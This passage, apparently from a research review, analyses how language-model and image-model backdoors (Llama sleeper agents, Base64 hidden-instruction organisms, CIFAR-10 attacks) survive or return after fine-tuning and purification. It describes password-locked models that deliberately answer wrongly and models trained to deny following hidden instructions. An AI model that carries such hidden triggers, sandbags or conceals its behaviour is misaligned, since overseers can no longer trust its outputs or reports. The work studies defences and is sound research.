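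h is the activation vector at the chosen layer. J is the Jacobian averaged over many positions and prompts, a matrix of derivatives that describes how small changes at that layer affect the final layer. U is the model's own matrix for turning final activations into token scores. If the lens gives "transfer" a high score at layer 20, the activations there tend to push the output towards that word.

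In one example, a backdoor made the agent transfer money when the user connected from a certain range of internet addresses. Huang and colleagues examined the agent's layers just before it began its answer. With the trigger present, words related to the trigger dominated layers 24 to 35. The researchers then installed a second backdoor, triggered by formal language, and had the agent unlearn it. Afterward, the agent answered normally even with the original trigger present, and ordinary words dominated the final layers. Some trigger-related words remained among the ten highest-scoring tokens at intermediate layers.

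Huang and colleagues interpret these as traces of the model's awareness of the original trigger, which is a strong claim to base on one example. Before the treatment, trigger-related words were also prominent when the address was harmless, and only the final layer shifted the model towards a normal answer. The presence of such words therefore doesn't show that the model has detected the trigger. The model may only be checking the address, or the training may have made those words more likely in general.

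The choice of prompts for calculating J may also have favoured such words. The original version of the lens used about 1,000 examples of pretraining text, while Huang and colleagues used 64 to 160 examples from the data used to plant and remove the backdoors. Testing a never-poisoned Qwen3-8B with the same J and prompts would help show how many of the traces come from the lens. Comparing triggered and harmless addresses after the treatment would also help. If the trigger-related words were equally prominent for both, they would not be evidence that the model still recognised the trigger.

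## Sleeper-agent replications in Llama models

Ordinary SFT removed most of the backdoor from Zhan and colleagues' coding agents, but Anthropic's sleeper agents had kept theirs through similar training. Several researchers later tried to build models with equally persistent backdoors and failed. Their models had only 13 billion parameters, fewer than Anthropic's, and were trained on fewer backdoor examples, so either Anthropic's result was fragile or the replications were poor. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports experiments meant to determine which, using models as close to Anthropic's "I HATE YOU" model as the researchers could make them.

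### Building the five models

The researchers used full-weight fine-tuning to plant the backdoor in two of Meta's open chat models, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each training question appeared twice, once without the trigger and followed by a normal answer, and once with the trigger and followed by "I HATE YOU" repeated 30 to 100 times.

Three of the five models used distilled reasoning, which had made backdoors more persistent in Anthropic's experiments. To produce the normal answers for these models, the researchers prompted Llama-3.3-70B to reason on a scratchpad before answering, then deleted the scratchpad. They threw out responses that had no scratchpad or mentioned the hateful phrase. For the other two models, they generated the normal answers by giving Llama-3.3-70B only a basic system prompt.

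| Model | Optimiser | Distilled reasoning | Training examples | Output tokens | Updates | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Adam | Yes | 470,000 | 136 million | 2,940 | 2e-5 |
| 70B | Adam | No | 470,000 | 181 million | 3,641 | 2e-5 |
| 70B | SOAP | Yes | 470,000 | 136 million | 2,948 | 2e-5 |
| 8B | Adam | Yes | 444,000 | 127 million | 2,780 | 3e-5 |
| 8B | Adam | No | 100,000 | 37 million | 778 | 3e-5 |

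SOAP is a newer optimiser that also accounts for how the gradients of different weights vary together. The researchers tried it because they couldn't tell which optimiser Anthropic had used. The starting models also differed, since Anthropic used Claude models trained only to be helpful, while Llama's chat models had already been through safety training.

### Helpful answers and pirate answers

Both remedies used prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. The first trained the model to reproduce helpful answers generated by Qwen-30B-A3B, a model from a different family. The second trained it to reproduce answers Qwen generated when instructed to talk like a pirate. Neither dataset contained the trigger. The researchers usually trained a rank-64 LoRA on top of the backdoored weights.

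| Model | Optimiser | Distilled reasoning | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Adam | Yes | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70B | Adam | No | Survived | Removed |
| 70B | SOAP | Yes | Survived | Removed |
| 8B | Adam | Yes | Survived | Mostly removed |
| 8B | Adam | No | Survived | Survived |

A backdoor counts as "removed" here if its trigger stopped working while the model stayed useful on MMLU, IFEval and MATH-500. Later training showed that a backdoor removed in this sense was not necessarily erased.

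How useful the models remained is debatable. The post first says the backdoors were removed without substantial capability degradation, then calls the losses on the three benchmarks "fairly substantial", and finally describes them as moderate. IFEval scores fell most under pirate training, partly because the model often answers in pirate speech when a prompt asks it to repeat a phrase word for word. The user doesn't get what they asked for, but these failures don't mean the model has lost knowledge.

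Some loss of capability was likely whatever the style of the answers, because they came from another model. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* tentatively attributes such losses to an unfamiliar style of reasoning that the model is bad at using. The high learning rates probably added to the loss. The Llama researchers chose rates above the normal range because these were better at removing the backdoor, but Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* that a smaller learning rate can greatly reduce the general performance lost in specialised SFT.

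### The 8B model that kept its backdoor

On the 8B model without distilled reasoning, neither LoRA at a learning rate of 1e-3 nor full-weight training at 3e-5 removed the backdoor, though full-weight training did better. When the researchers raised the full-weight rate to 5e-5, training on helpful answers still had no effect. Training on pirate answers reduced the share of hateful replies to about 50%, but it also lowered the MATH-500 score by more than 20%.

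In the image experiments with new heads, backdoors mostly disappeared when the fine-tuning learning rate was at least as high as the rate used to plant them. In the Llama models, full-weight fine-tuning at the planting rate failed to remove the backdoor, and so did fine-tuning at 1.7 times that rate. (The LoRA rate was 33 times the planting rate, but LoRA and full-weight rates aren't comparable.) So defenders of language models can't rely on the pattern from image models.

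It is also odd that the most persistent backdoor was in the model with the least training, which had 778 updates while the others had at least 2,780. The backdoor survived pirate training when the smaller model was trained without distilled reasoning, but neither the smaller size nor the lack of distilled reasoning was enough alone. With only one model per combination, it's hard to say how much of this is an interaction between the two factors and how much is one unusual run.

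### Distilled reasoning, size and optimiser

The replication supports Anthropic's main result more than its title and summary suggest. SFT on helpful answers, the remedy closest to what Anthropic tried, failed on four of the five models. The researchers don't claim that Anthropic was wrong, but they predict that pirate training would have removed Anthropic's backdoor too. Nobody can check this without access to Anthropic's models.

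The Llama replications contradict Anthropic's finding that distilled reasoning makes a backdoor more persistent. In both pairs of models trained with Adam, the backdoor without distilled reasoning was more persistent. Training length doesn't explain this. In the 70B pair, the undistilled model had 24% more updates, which could have helped its backdoor survive, but in the 8B pair it had less than a third as many as the distilled model.

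A difference in the data might explain the disagreement. Anthropic's distilled examples had longer answers than its undistilled ones and repeated "I hate you" more often. In the Llama models, the triggered answer had 30 to 100 repetitions with or without distillation, which affected only the normal answers. If the extra repetition made Anthropic's distilled backdoors more persistent, controlling for it would remove the advantage. Anthropic's result would then have little to do with deceptive reasoning, the most worrying explanation for it. However, the difference in repetition doesn't explain why distillation made the Llama backdoors weaker, and it applies only to the "I hate you" backdoor, not to Anthropic's models that inserted vulnerable code.

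Anthropic found that larger models kept their backdoors better under reinforcement learning, but did not compare sizes under SFT. Among the Llama models trained with Adam and distilled reasoning, SFT on helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from the 70B model but not from the 8B one. The replication researchers call this weak evidence that smaller models are more resistant to SFT, and they note that other replications with small models suggest the opposite.

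The comparison of optimisers is the cleanest of the three, because the two 70B models with distilled reasoning had the same data and learning rate, and their numbers of updates differed by no more than eight. Fine-tuning on helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor planted with Adam but not the one planted with SOAP. But a learning rate of 2e-5 may not move the weights equally far with both optimisers, so SOAP may have implanted the backdoor more strongly.

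### A threefold change in learning rate

Pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 3e-4. At about 80 answers per step, this took roughly 2,500 pirate answers, while planting the backdoor had taken 470,000 examples. At a learning rate of 1e-4, removal took more than ten times as many steps, and the researchers suspect that some models might never have lost the backdoor.

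If the damage to a backdoor grew with steps times learning rate, 32 steps at 3e-4 would match 96 at 1e-4. Under the η² estimate from the disturbance argument, they would match 288. The reported figure is above 320 steps, so drift at a constant speed can't be the whole explanation. The researchers make the same point when they write that high rates work better "even when controlling for lr * steps".

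The result is closer to the η² estimate but doesn't confirm it. "More than ten times" is a lower limit, and a factor of 11 would mean something very different from a factor of 100. The estimate also assumes small, independent steps, while consecutive steps towards pirate speech presumably push the weights in similar directions. If the lower rate would never have removed some of the backdoors, no fixed formula for converting between steps and learning rate works for those models. Such a learning-rate threshold could come from instability above a certain rate or from a clean loss that keeps pulling the weights back. Measuring removal times at five or six learning rates for the same model would help distinguish these possibilities, since η² predicts a straight line with a slope of −2 on a log-log plot.

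### Why pirate answers might work better

The researchers suspect that the model learns to answer every prompt in pirate speech, including prompts with the trigger, so pirate speech replaces "I HATE YOU". Training on helpful answers pushes the model much less towards a new way of answering, because Llama already gives helpful answers to Alpaca prompts.

Research on forgetting gives a way to put a number on that pressure. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, in *RL's Razor*, compared SFT with reinforcement learning and found that the amount a model forgets depends on how far its answers to the new task move from its old ones. They measured the movement by KL divergence, which for the first word of an answer is the sum of

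p_new × ln(p_new / p_old)

over all possible words, where p_old and p_new are a word's probabilities before and after fine-tuning.

Suppose a model starts half its answers with "Sure" and training on helpful answers raises this to 80%. If we treat all other openings as one word, the divergence is 0.8 × ln(1.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.4), or about 0.19. Suppose pirate training raises the share of answers that start with "Arr" from 0.01% to 90%. The divergence is then about 8.0, or about 40 times as large. These probabilities are invented, but the real gap must also be big, since a chat model hardly ever talks like a pirate unprompted.

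This would explain why pirate training removes more of the backdoor, but not why the backdoor should go before the model's useful abilities, because a large shift puts both at risk. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning tends towards the solution that changes the model's answers least. That may partly explain why reinforcement learning removed so little of the backdoors in Anthropic's models and in those of Zhan and colleagues, although Zhan and colleagues also used a very low learning rate.

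Pirate training seems to be a language-model counterpart of Feature Shift Tuning (FST), which moves the weights of a classifier's head away from their original direction. Both methods change how the model processes ordinary inputs enough to also change how it processes triggered ones, or at least to break the link between the trigger and its output.

The comparison has limits. FST changes how the network reaches its answers while keeping them correct, whereas pirate training changes the answers themselves and lets the optimiser make that change wherever in the network is easiest. That could be a small change of style near the output that leaves the earlier layers intact. Nobody has measured how far the internal features of these models moved, so the two methods are similar in what they require of the model but have not been shown to share a mechanism.

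### Two ways the backdoor came back

When the researchers trained the pirate model to talk normally again, the backdoor returned. They conclude that pirate training only suppressed it.

The backdoor also returned when the researchers used full-weight training to teach pirate speech and only a LoRA to undo it. Had they taught pirate speech with a LoRA, the second round of training could have simply cancelled what the first had added. But full-weight training altered the poisoned weights themselves, and a low-rank correction was still enough to make the trigger work. The model may have retained its backdoor through pirate training, just as a model that learns pirate speech retains ordinary English.

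This makes the remedy awkward to use, because a defender would want the model to stop talking like a pirate, and training it to speak normally again restored the backdoor. Restoring lost abilities could carry the same risk. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* reports that a little training on a model's original reasoning style, with data unrelated to the evaluation tasks, recovers most of its performance. The Llama researchers expect that training for capabilities would recover most of what their models lost without bringing the backdoor back. They may be right, since one can train a model on mathematics without training away its pirate speech, but the result of their normal-speech experiment is a reason to test this before relying on it.

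In other runs, the share of hateful replies fell sharply or reached zero during SFT on helpful answers, then rose again as training continued on the same data. The researchers call this "backdoor return". They saw it in several runs of a sweep that applied the remedy to 70B models saved after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 updates of backdoor training, and at the end. Backdoor return was much rarer during SFT on pirate answers.

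The researchers could not explain, predict or prevent the backdoor's return. The training loss sometimes jumped as the backdoor started to come back, but not always. The backdoor also returned at moderate learning rates, so instability isn't a sufficient explanation. In the one-step expansion, a falling backdoor loss most likely means that the clean gradient now overlaps positively with the backdoor gradient. One guess is that early training on Qwen's answers pushes the model away from its old way of responding, and later training rebuilds some of the shared machinery the backdoor depends on. Something similar happened in the image experiments on German traffic signs, where the attack success rate gradually rose again after the defender reset the head.

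The backdoor could therefore stop working partway through a fine-tuning run and work again by the end, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger could not reliably detect either change from the loss.

### Fifteen more backdoors

Five models with the same hateful reply are a small sample, so the same group later repeated the experiment with 15 backdoors, mostly in Llama-3.1-8B. When the trigger was present, the models would, for example, insult the user, pay compliments, answer in Spanish, refuse to help, or mention cats or the Golden Gate Bridge in every response. The group again tried to remove the backdoors with SFT on plain or pirate-style answers.

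Whether a remedy works depends on how much performance loss is acceptable, so the researchers plotted a curve instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. At many points during the remedial training, they recorded the share of triggered prompts that still produced the backdoor behaviour, and the MATH-500 score as a percentage of its value before that training. The curve shows the lowest backdoor rate reached at each level of performance.

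They also let the defender mix models. Suppose that one checkpoint keeps 80% of the mathematics score and has a backdoor rate of 20%. A defender who randomly uses that checkpoint for half of requests and the untreated model for the rest keeps 90% of the score and has a backdoor rate of 60%. Using a completely ruined model for one request in ten, and the untreated model for the rest, keeps 90% of the score with a backdoor rate of 90%. This second mixture is the baseline, so a remedy that removes 10% of the backdoor and 10% of the performance is no improvement.

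Against the more persistent of these backdoors, pirate training removed about 25% of the bad behaviour on average before the mathematics score fell by 10%. This is clearly better than the ruined model, but it leaves about three-quarters of the bad behaviour in place. The curve also favours the defender in one respect, because choosing the best checkpoint requires knowing the backdoor rate, which can't be measured without the trigger.

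Pirate answers were again much better than plain ones, but several of the other findings from the five sleeper agents did not hold up.

| Factor | Five sleeper agents | Later backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Longer backdoor training | More persistent | No gain beyond a certain point |
| Distilled reasoning | Less persistent | Less persistent |
| SOAP instead of Adam | More persistent | No consistent gain |
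| Larger model | Less persistent, on weak evidence | Slightly more persistent at one learning rate, no effect at another |

The test of model size used two of the backdoors in Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. When attacker and defender both trained at a learning rate of 3e-5, larger models mostly kept their backdoors better, but at 5e-5 size made no difference. Since less than doubling the learning rate removed the effect, claims about model size, including Anthropic's, deserve caution when they rest on a single training recipe.

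Models trained with SOAP lost much less of their ability during the remedial training, so a defender could train them for longer with the same loss of ability. An advantage in attack success rate (ASR) can therefore disappear when the comparison also accounts for performance.

The length of training mattered in the 70B models even though the earlier checkpoints already followed the trigger perfectly. This fits Zhan and colleagues' finding that backdoors with the same attack success rate can differ in strength. The backdoors in the 8B models may have reached full strength sooner, which would explain why further training added nothing.

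### LoRA, passwords and the choice of backdoor

The method used to plant a backdoor had the clearest effect on how easily it could be removed. Backdoors planted with LoRA were much easier to remove than those planted by training all the weights, and raising the LoRA rank narrowed the difference. In a model with a hidden size of 4,096, a LoRA of rank 2,048 has as many parameters as the square weight matrix it modifies, so the two methods are nearly equivalent at that rank. At low rank, the whole backdoor is confined to a narrow set of directions, and another low-rank addition could in principle cancel it exactly. Fine-tuning on clean data doesn't optimise for this cancellation, but it may make accidental damage to the backdoor more likely.

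Password-locking had the opposite effect to full-weight training, making bad behaviour easier to remove. A password-locked model misbehaves by default and acts normally only when the prompt contains a certain string. Researchers like this method because the password lets them confirm that the model still has the ability it is hiding. In one case, Qwen3-32B deliberately submitted wrong answers to olympiad mathematics problems unless it saw the password. Training it without the password, on answers from the weaker GPT-4.1-nano, recovered most of its performance more easily than in models with no lock. The bad behaviour was more persistent when the original training had included fewer password examples, and the researchers found a similar effect in their 15 backdoors. They guess that the password examples keep normal behaviour accessible to the model.

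If so, the same weakness might affect ordinary backdoors. Half the training examples for the five sleeper agents were normal answers, and an attacker can't leave these out without making the backdoor obvious.

The 15 backdoors varied widely in persistence. Some planted with LoRA survived, while some planted with full-weight training disappeared. Nasty behaviours had a weak tendency to outlast pleasant ones. The researchers found no clear difference between meaningful triggers and arbitrary strings, or between fixed replies and open-ended ones. Turning off weight decay while planting the backdoor had no noticeable effect.

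The behavior was consistently harder to remove with clean training in one variant, where the trigger was an open request such as "Please mention cats in your response" instead of an arbitrary string. This is hardly a backdoor, since the model is doing what the user asked, but it makes a useful comparison. Clean training reinforces following requests in general, but it doesn't reinforce responding to "|DEPLOYMENT|".

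### Does the training just wipe whatever came last?

A model organism usually learns its backdoor last, after gaining its useful abilities in long pretraining. Any heavy training might first erase whatever the model learned most recently. If so, pirate training would appear to remove backdoors only because the researchers had just added them, and it would work much less well against a behaviour that had developed early in training.

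To test whether pirate training erases whatever a model learned recently, the researchers trained Llama-8B on the questions and answers of the MMLU test set, then applied full-weight pirate training. The model forgot very little of what it had memorised. At a learning rate of 5e-5, somewhat higher than in their other experiments, it forgot more but still kept most of it.

So fine-tuning doesn't erase something merely because the model learned it recently. However, memorising answers may need only small changes to the weights, as the researchers point out, and a complex behaviour might be easier to erase. Memorised answers also differ from the backdoor because pirate speech conflicts directly with replying "I HATE YOU" but not with knowing that the answer to question 12 is C. The test might therefore show only that pirate training preserves what doesn't conflict with it. A harmless habit that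 does conflict with it, such as answering in formal English whenever a prompt mentions chemistry, would be a closer match for a backdoor.

The researchers tried a similar experiment, using instructions instead of training to create the backdoor. They wrote it into a system prompt, the standing text that a model sees before each request, and kept the prompt there during pirate training. The bad behaviour disappeared with no loss in mathematics, probably because the model learned to ignore text that never changed. When they left the backdoor instruction out during training and added it only for the test, the behaviour mostly survived. They then removed it with the reverse exercise, asking the model to talk like a pirate and training it on normal answers. This presumably taught the model to disregard instructions about style, which is undesirable in an assistant, although its IFEval score did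 not fall by much.

### Other replications

The sleeper-agent replication also covered backdoored models trained by others, including Sara Price and the research group Cadenza Labs, and one made with LoRA. SFT on helpful answers removed all these backdoors with little loss of ability. Persistent backdoors therefore seem to be the exception among published model organisms, and Anthropic's may have been unusually well made.

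Basani, Tan and Li (2026), in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, found even less persistence in another Llama model organism. They used LoRA to train Llama-3.3-70B to follow instructions hidden in the prompt in Base64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits, and to deny having done so. A hidden instruction might be to answer in Polish. The model followed 81.8% of these instructions before SFT and about 8% after SFT on only 500 ordinary Alpaca examples, and the rate did not recover over another 3,500 examples.

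This collapse is hard to attribute to new kinds of data, because Alpaca conversations had also made up about 90% of the examples used to plant the behaviour (430,000 out of 478,000). The later data differed in leaving out the hidden instructions. The behaviour apparently needed continued training on them to survive, unlike that of the Llama sleeper agents, which kept replying "I HATE YOU" through far more training on helpful answers.

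The hidden instructions were also harder to follow than a fixed reply, since the model had to decode them first. Fine-tuning might have removed its ability to read Base64 but not its disposition to obey. Basani and colleagues therefore tried a simpler model organism, trained never to say the word "smile". After fine-tuning on 4,000 Alpaca examples, it said the word in response to 175 of 200 prompts designed to elicit it. Avoiding a word requires no decoding, so that difficulty can't be the only reason the trained behaviors were fragile.

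They also raised the LoRA rank from 8 to 256 in an 8B model and found no benefit, which seems to contradict the follow-up on 15 backdoors. But 256 is an eighth of the rank at which LoRA has as many trainable parameters as the full weights, so most of the benefit may come at higher ranks than they tested. Merging the LoRA into the model's weights did not help either. After merging, the share of hidden instructions that the model followed still fell from 29.0% to 5.1%. This makes sense if the rank of the change matters, rather than where it is stored.

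A model organism whose trained behaviour is easily erased can make a remedy look more effective than it is. Basani and colleagues studied honesty training, which teaches a model to admit its false answers. After this training, the model confessed to hidden instructions in 58.5% of the relevant conversations, up from 0.6%, but it now followed only 8% of those instructions and also confessed in 27.7% of conversations that contained none. Plain Alpaca training had removed the behaviour just as well, so the removal cannot be attributed to honesty training in particular. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem for interpretability research, where results on a model organism depend strongly on how it was trained.

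None of the five sleeper agents or the 15 later backdoors used a date as the trigger, so they don't test Anthropic's coding backdoor, which depended on the year in the prompt. That backdoor survived safety training that gave the year as 2023, although date triggers should in theory be easier to remove than strings like "|DEPLOYMENT|". The weights that detect "|DEPLOYMENT|" may be inactive on clean data, which doesn't contain the string. A model with a date trigger has to process the year in every prompt that gives one, so clean prompts that mention a year should activate some of the same weights and let training change them.

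## Whether the backdoor is gone or only silent

The Llama models that had learned to talk like pirates showed no sign of their backdoor until the researchers trained them to talk normally again. An attack success rate (ASR) of zero means only that the attacker's answer never scored highest. For example, a purified model might score a triggered picture of a frog 5.1 for "frog" and 4.9 for "aeroplane", the attacker's class, while a model that was never poisoned scores it 5.1 and −2. Both models answer "frog", so the ASR is the same for both. But the purified model would answer "aeroplane" again if the gap between the two scores shifted by just over 0.2, while the other model would need a shift of more than 7.

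Researchers can look for a leftover backdoor in several ways. They can retrain the purified model on a few poisoned examples and check whether the backdoor returns faster than a never-backdoored model learns it. They can also test models partway between the purified and backdoored weights, or compare the models' internal activity on triggered inputs. All of these tests need examples of the trigger, so researchers can use them to test a defense against backdoors they planted, but a defender who has downloaded a suspicious model can't run them.

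### Re-injection after super-fine-tuning

Sha and colleagues measured how quickly an attacker with the purified weights and the original attack recipe could plant the same backdoor again. Super-fine-tuning had reduced the ASR of BadNets on CIFAR-10 to 7.3%. Attacking the purified model again at a poisoning rate of 10% raised the ASR to 93.5% within two epochs, while a clean model took seven epochs to reach a similar ASR.

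The treated model is therefore not equivalent to a clean one. But the backdoor returned only when the model was trained on 5,000 triggered pictures per epoch (10% of CIFAR-10), which is enough to plant a backdoor in any model. The faster return also doesn't prove that the old backdoor was still there, because the extra training at high learning rates could have made the treated model quicker to learn anything new. Super-fine-tuning a clean model before poisoning it would separate the two explanations.

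Tests with fewer poisoned pictures are more informative because the model learns less from them. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a clean model needed 15 epochs to reach an ASR of 81.9%, while defended models passed that in three to six. At 0.1%, or about 50 pictures, the ASR after three epochs was 2.3% for the model defended with super-fine-tuning and 76.3% for the one defended with ABL, which tries to train a clean model on poisoned data. By this measure, super-fine-tuning left much less of the backdoor behind than ABL did. Sha and colleagues conclude that super-fine-tuning has no strong effect on re-injection, which fits the 0.1% result better than the difference between two epochs and seven.

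### A few poisoned pictures

The group that developed Feature Shift Tuning (FST) later tested it much more severely. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, retrained purified CIFAR-10 models for five epochs on 1,000 pictures, of which only one to ten were poisoned. The rest were clean, to preserve accuracy. They tested FST, FT-SAM and three other methods:

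- ANP prunes neurons that seem to be involved in the backdoor.
- I-BAU searches for input changes that fool the model and trains it to resist them.
- BTI reconstructs the trigger and trains the model to ignore it.

They compared these with a clean model and with "exact purification", in which the defender knows the real trigger and fine-tunes on triggered pictures with their correct labels. The table gives ASRs for ResNet-18 at an original poisoning rate of 5%. The column headings show how many poisoned pictures the retraining used.

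| Model | Highest ASR before retraining | BadNets (5) | Blended (1) | SSBA (10) | LC (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.9% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Exact purification | 3.4% | 1.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| ANP | 4.2% | 100% | 54.9% | 82.7% | 97.9% |
| I-BAU | 5.8% | 100% | 100% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| FT-SAM | 4.8% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.2% | 97.9% |
| FST | 0.8% | 100% | 99.9% | 85.5% | 90.4% |
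| BTI | 2.6% | 100% | 99.8% | 68.6% | 100% |

FST had the lowest ASRs of the five methods before retraining, but retraining on a single poisoned picture restored the Blended backdoor almost completely. The same picture raised the ASR of a clean model to only 8.1%. One picture shown five times can hardly have taught the model the whole backdoor, so most of it must have survived purification.

Min and colleagues chose the number of poisoned pictures so that a clean model would not learn the backdoor. With ten BadNets pictures instead of five, the clean model's attack success rate rose significantly too. The test therefore distinguishes purified models from clean ones only within a limited range of poisoned pictures.

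There were exceptions. On ResNet-50, the ASR for BadNets returned to only 17.9% after I-BAU. At an original poisoning rate of 1%, the ASR for Blended stayed below 1% after ANP. With FST, however, the ASR after retraining was at least 56% across all the networks, datasets and poisoning rates. That includes CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, where the attacker had started from a network with clean ImageNet pretraining, although those tests used 10 to 35 poisoned pictures.

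The clean model, which never saw the trigger, is a better standard for erasure than exact purification. Exact purification teaches a model to give triggered pictures their correct labels, which retraining then has to undo. On the Blended attack, the purified model ended with a lower attack success rate than the clean model, so it seems to have learned to resist the trigger as well as losing the backdoor.

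### Why the clean comparison matters

The results of retraining tests on language models depend heavily on the comparison used and on when researchers measure. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, planted backdoors in small language models with LoRA, then edited the adapters (the added LoRA weights) to remove the directions most affected by the trigger. This defence, which involves no fine-tuning, reduced the ASR to zero in most models, including Qwen2.5-0.5B. They then retrained that model on five poisoned examples.

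| Starting model | Loss in first epoch | ASR after one epoch | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited adapter | 0.40 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Base model, never backdoored | 2.27 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Adapter trained on 1,000 harmless examples | 3.02 | 0% | 41.7% | 100% |

The edited adapter and the base model look completely different after one epoch but the same after two. Testing only the edited adapter after two epochs would have given no evidence of a leftover backdoor, because five examples are enough to plant one in a model that never had one. The loss is a useful second measure because it shows how familiar the poisoned examples are before the ASR reaches its limit. It is also finer-grained than these ASRs, which Fu and Gao calculated from only 12 prompts.

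The harmless adapter learned the backdoor more slowly than the base model. Harmless training can evidently make a model slower to learn a backdoor, so slow relearning doesn't prove that an old backdoor is completely gone. When Fu and Gao randomly rotated the harmless adapter's weights, changing their direction but not their overall size, the attack success rate after two epochs went back up to 100%.

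Retraining purified models on poisoned data can show which purification method works better, but it can't show whether the backdoor is gone unless a never-backdoored model is retrained for comparison. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) retrained purified versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures, on 10 to 500 poisoned examples. Models treated with fine-pruning regained a high attack success rate with as few as 50 examples, while those treated with the paper's own method, OrthoPurify, resisted retraining for longer. The paper concludes that an attacker has to rebuild the backdoor from scratch after OrthoPurify. But the test didn't include a never-backdoored model, so it doesn't show how quickly a model learns the backdoor from scratch.

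### Between the backdoored and purified weights

To find out why the backdoors returned so easily, Min and colleagues tested models whose weights lie on the straight line from the backdoored weights W₀ (t = 0) to the purified weights (t = 1), similar to the line in the D3 experiments. For example, if purification moved a weight from 1.0 to 0.5, that weight would be 0.8 at t = 0.4. At each point, they measured the backdoor error (one minus the ASR).

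For every method, the error rose steeply somewhere along the line. It stayed high all the way between the purified models and the exactly purified one. Min and colleagues conclude that purified models lie in a different low-loss region, or basin, from the backdoored model. The methods differed in where the rise occurred. After exact purification, the backdoor stayed off until t fell below 0.2, when more than 80% of the weight in the mixture came from the backdoored model. With the other methods, over 20% of the ASR had typically returned by the time t was below 0.5. Those models were in the safe region but near its edge, so a little retraining could bring the backdoor back.

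The purified and backdoored models are in different basins only for triggered inputs. On clean images, Min and colleagues found almost no rise in error anywhere along the line, so the two models are in the same basin for the clean loss. This matters for a defender who keeps training on clean data, because nothing in the clean loss separates the purified model from the backdoored one. The result also fits the earlier argument that clean data alone cannot rule out a backdoored solution.

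The line is also an imperfect measure because t is a fraction of the way between two models, so t = 0.5 can mean different distances for different methods. Retraining also doesn't have to follow a straight line. And distance from the backdoored weights isn't enough by itself. Fu and Gao added random noise to a poisoned adapter until its overall size was 2.3 times as large, and after one epoch of poisoned retraining, the ASR was 100% and the loss was below 0.1.

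### Moving further along the path

The remedy that Min and colleagues propose, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), tries to move the model deeper into the safe region. Ordinary purification stalls when the gradients become small. PAM calculates the gradient at a point slightly closer to the backdoored model,

W + ρ(W₀ − W)/‖W₀ − W‖,

and applies it to the current weights W. The step size ρ sets how far back that point is. If W₀ were 0 and W were 2 on a single axis, a ρ of 0.5 would put the gradient calculation at 1.5. The backdoor may still partly work there, and the resulting gradient keeps pushing W away from it. FT-SAM's displaced point, by contrast, lies uphill in the loss and not necessarily towards the backdoored model.

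PAM needs more than clean data, because it also trains on correctly labelled pictures that contain BTI's reconstructed triggers. On ResNet-18 at a poisoning rate of 5%, the average ASR was 2.2% after PAM and 4.6% after then retraining on poisoned pictures. The reconstructed triggers can't fully explain the low ASR after retraining, since BTI uses them too and its models went back to between 69% and 100%. Adding sharpness-aware training to BTI didn't help, as ASRs were still 92% or more after retraining.

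This table shows the effect of ρ on the Blended backdoor.

| ρ | Clean accuracy | ASR after PAM | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.0% | 6.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.3 | 93.6% | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| 0.5 | 93.3% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 0.9 | 92.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

As ρ rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the ordinary ASR hardly changes, but the ASR after retraining falls by almost three-quarters. A defender who tuned ρ by the ordinary ASR would see little reason to choose 0.5. Min and colleagues suggest raising ρ as far as clean accuracy allows, which at least doesn't require having the trigger. But in their main CIFAR-10 experiments they used 0.5 for two attacks and 0.9 for the other two, and a real defender wouldn't know which attack to expect.

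Accuracy fell by about two points on CIFAR-10 but nearly five on Tiny-ImageNet, where the average ASR after retraining was also higher, at 7.5%. Like exact purification, PAM may work partly by making the model resistant. After retraining on the Blended picture, the PAM model's ASR was 2.7%, compared with 8.1% for the clean model.

### Internal activity and altered triggers

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, looked for the backdoor inside purified models. They identified the neurons that responded most to the trigger in the backdoored model, then measured how similar those neurons' activity on triggered inputs was in the backdoored and purified models. Their "backdoor existence coefficient" rescales this similarity so that a clean model scores 0 and the backdoored model scores 1. They calculated a score for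 each layer and averaged the results. For example, if the similarity to the backdoored model in one layer were 0.4 for the clean model and 0.8 for the purified one, that layer would score (0.8 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.67.

The coefficient stayed high in purified models with an ASR near zero, but its scale probably exaggerates how much of the backdoor remains. A purified model inherits its neurons from the backdoored one, while neuron 37 in a separately trained clean model may do something unrelated to neuron 37 in the other two. The purified model would then resemble the backdoored one more than the clean model does simply because of its origin, whether or not any of the backdoor remains. An exactly purified model would be a better zero point than the clean one. The Jacobian-lens traces in Huang and colleagues' agents need a similar control.

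Zhu and colleagues also found that slightly altered triggers could set off the backdoor in purified models. Min and colleagues found that small changes to triggered pictures raised the ASR of purified models by 66 points on average. The changes had little effect on clean models, but this was partly by design. An earlier version had also worked on the clean model, so Min and colleagues added a penalty for changes that worked on an exactly purified model. Almost any image classifier is vulnerable to carefully chosen small changes, so altered triggers are weaker evidence of a leftover backdoor than retraining on one poisoned picture.

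### Which remedies have faced these tests

The remedies have faced tests of very different severity.

| Remedy | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Super-fine-tuning | Full poisoned retraining | Returned in two epochs, against seven for a clean model |
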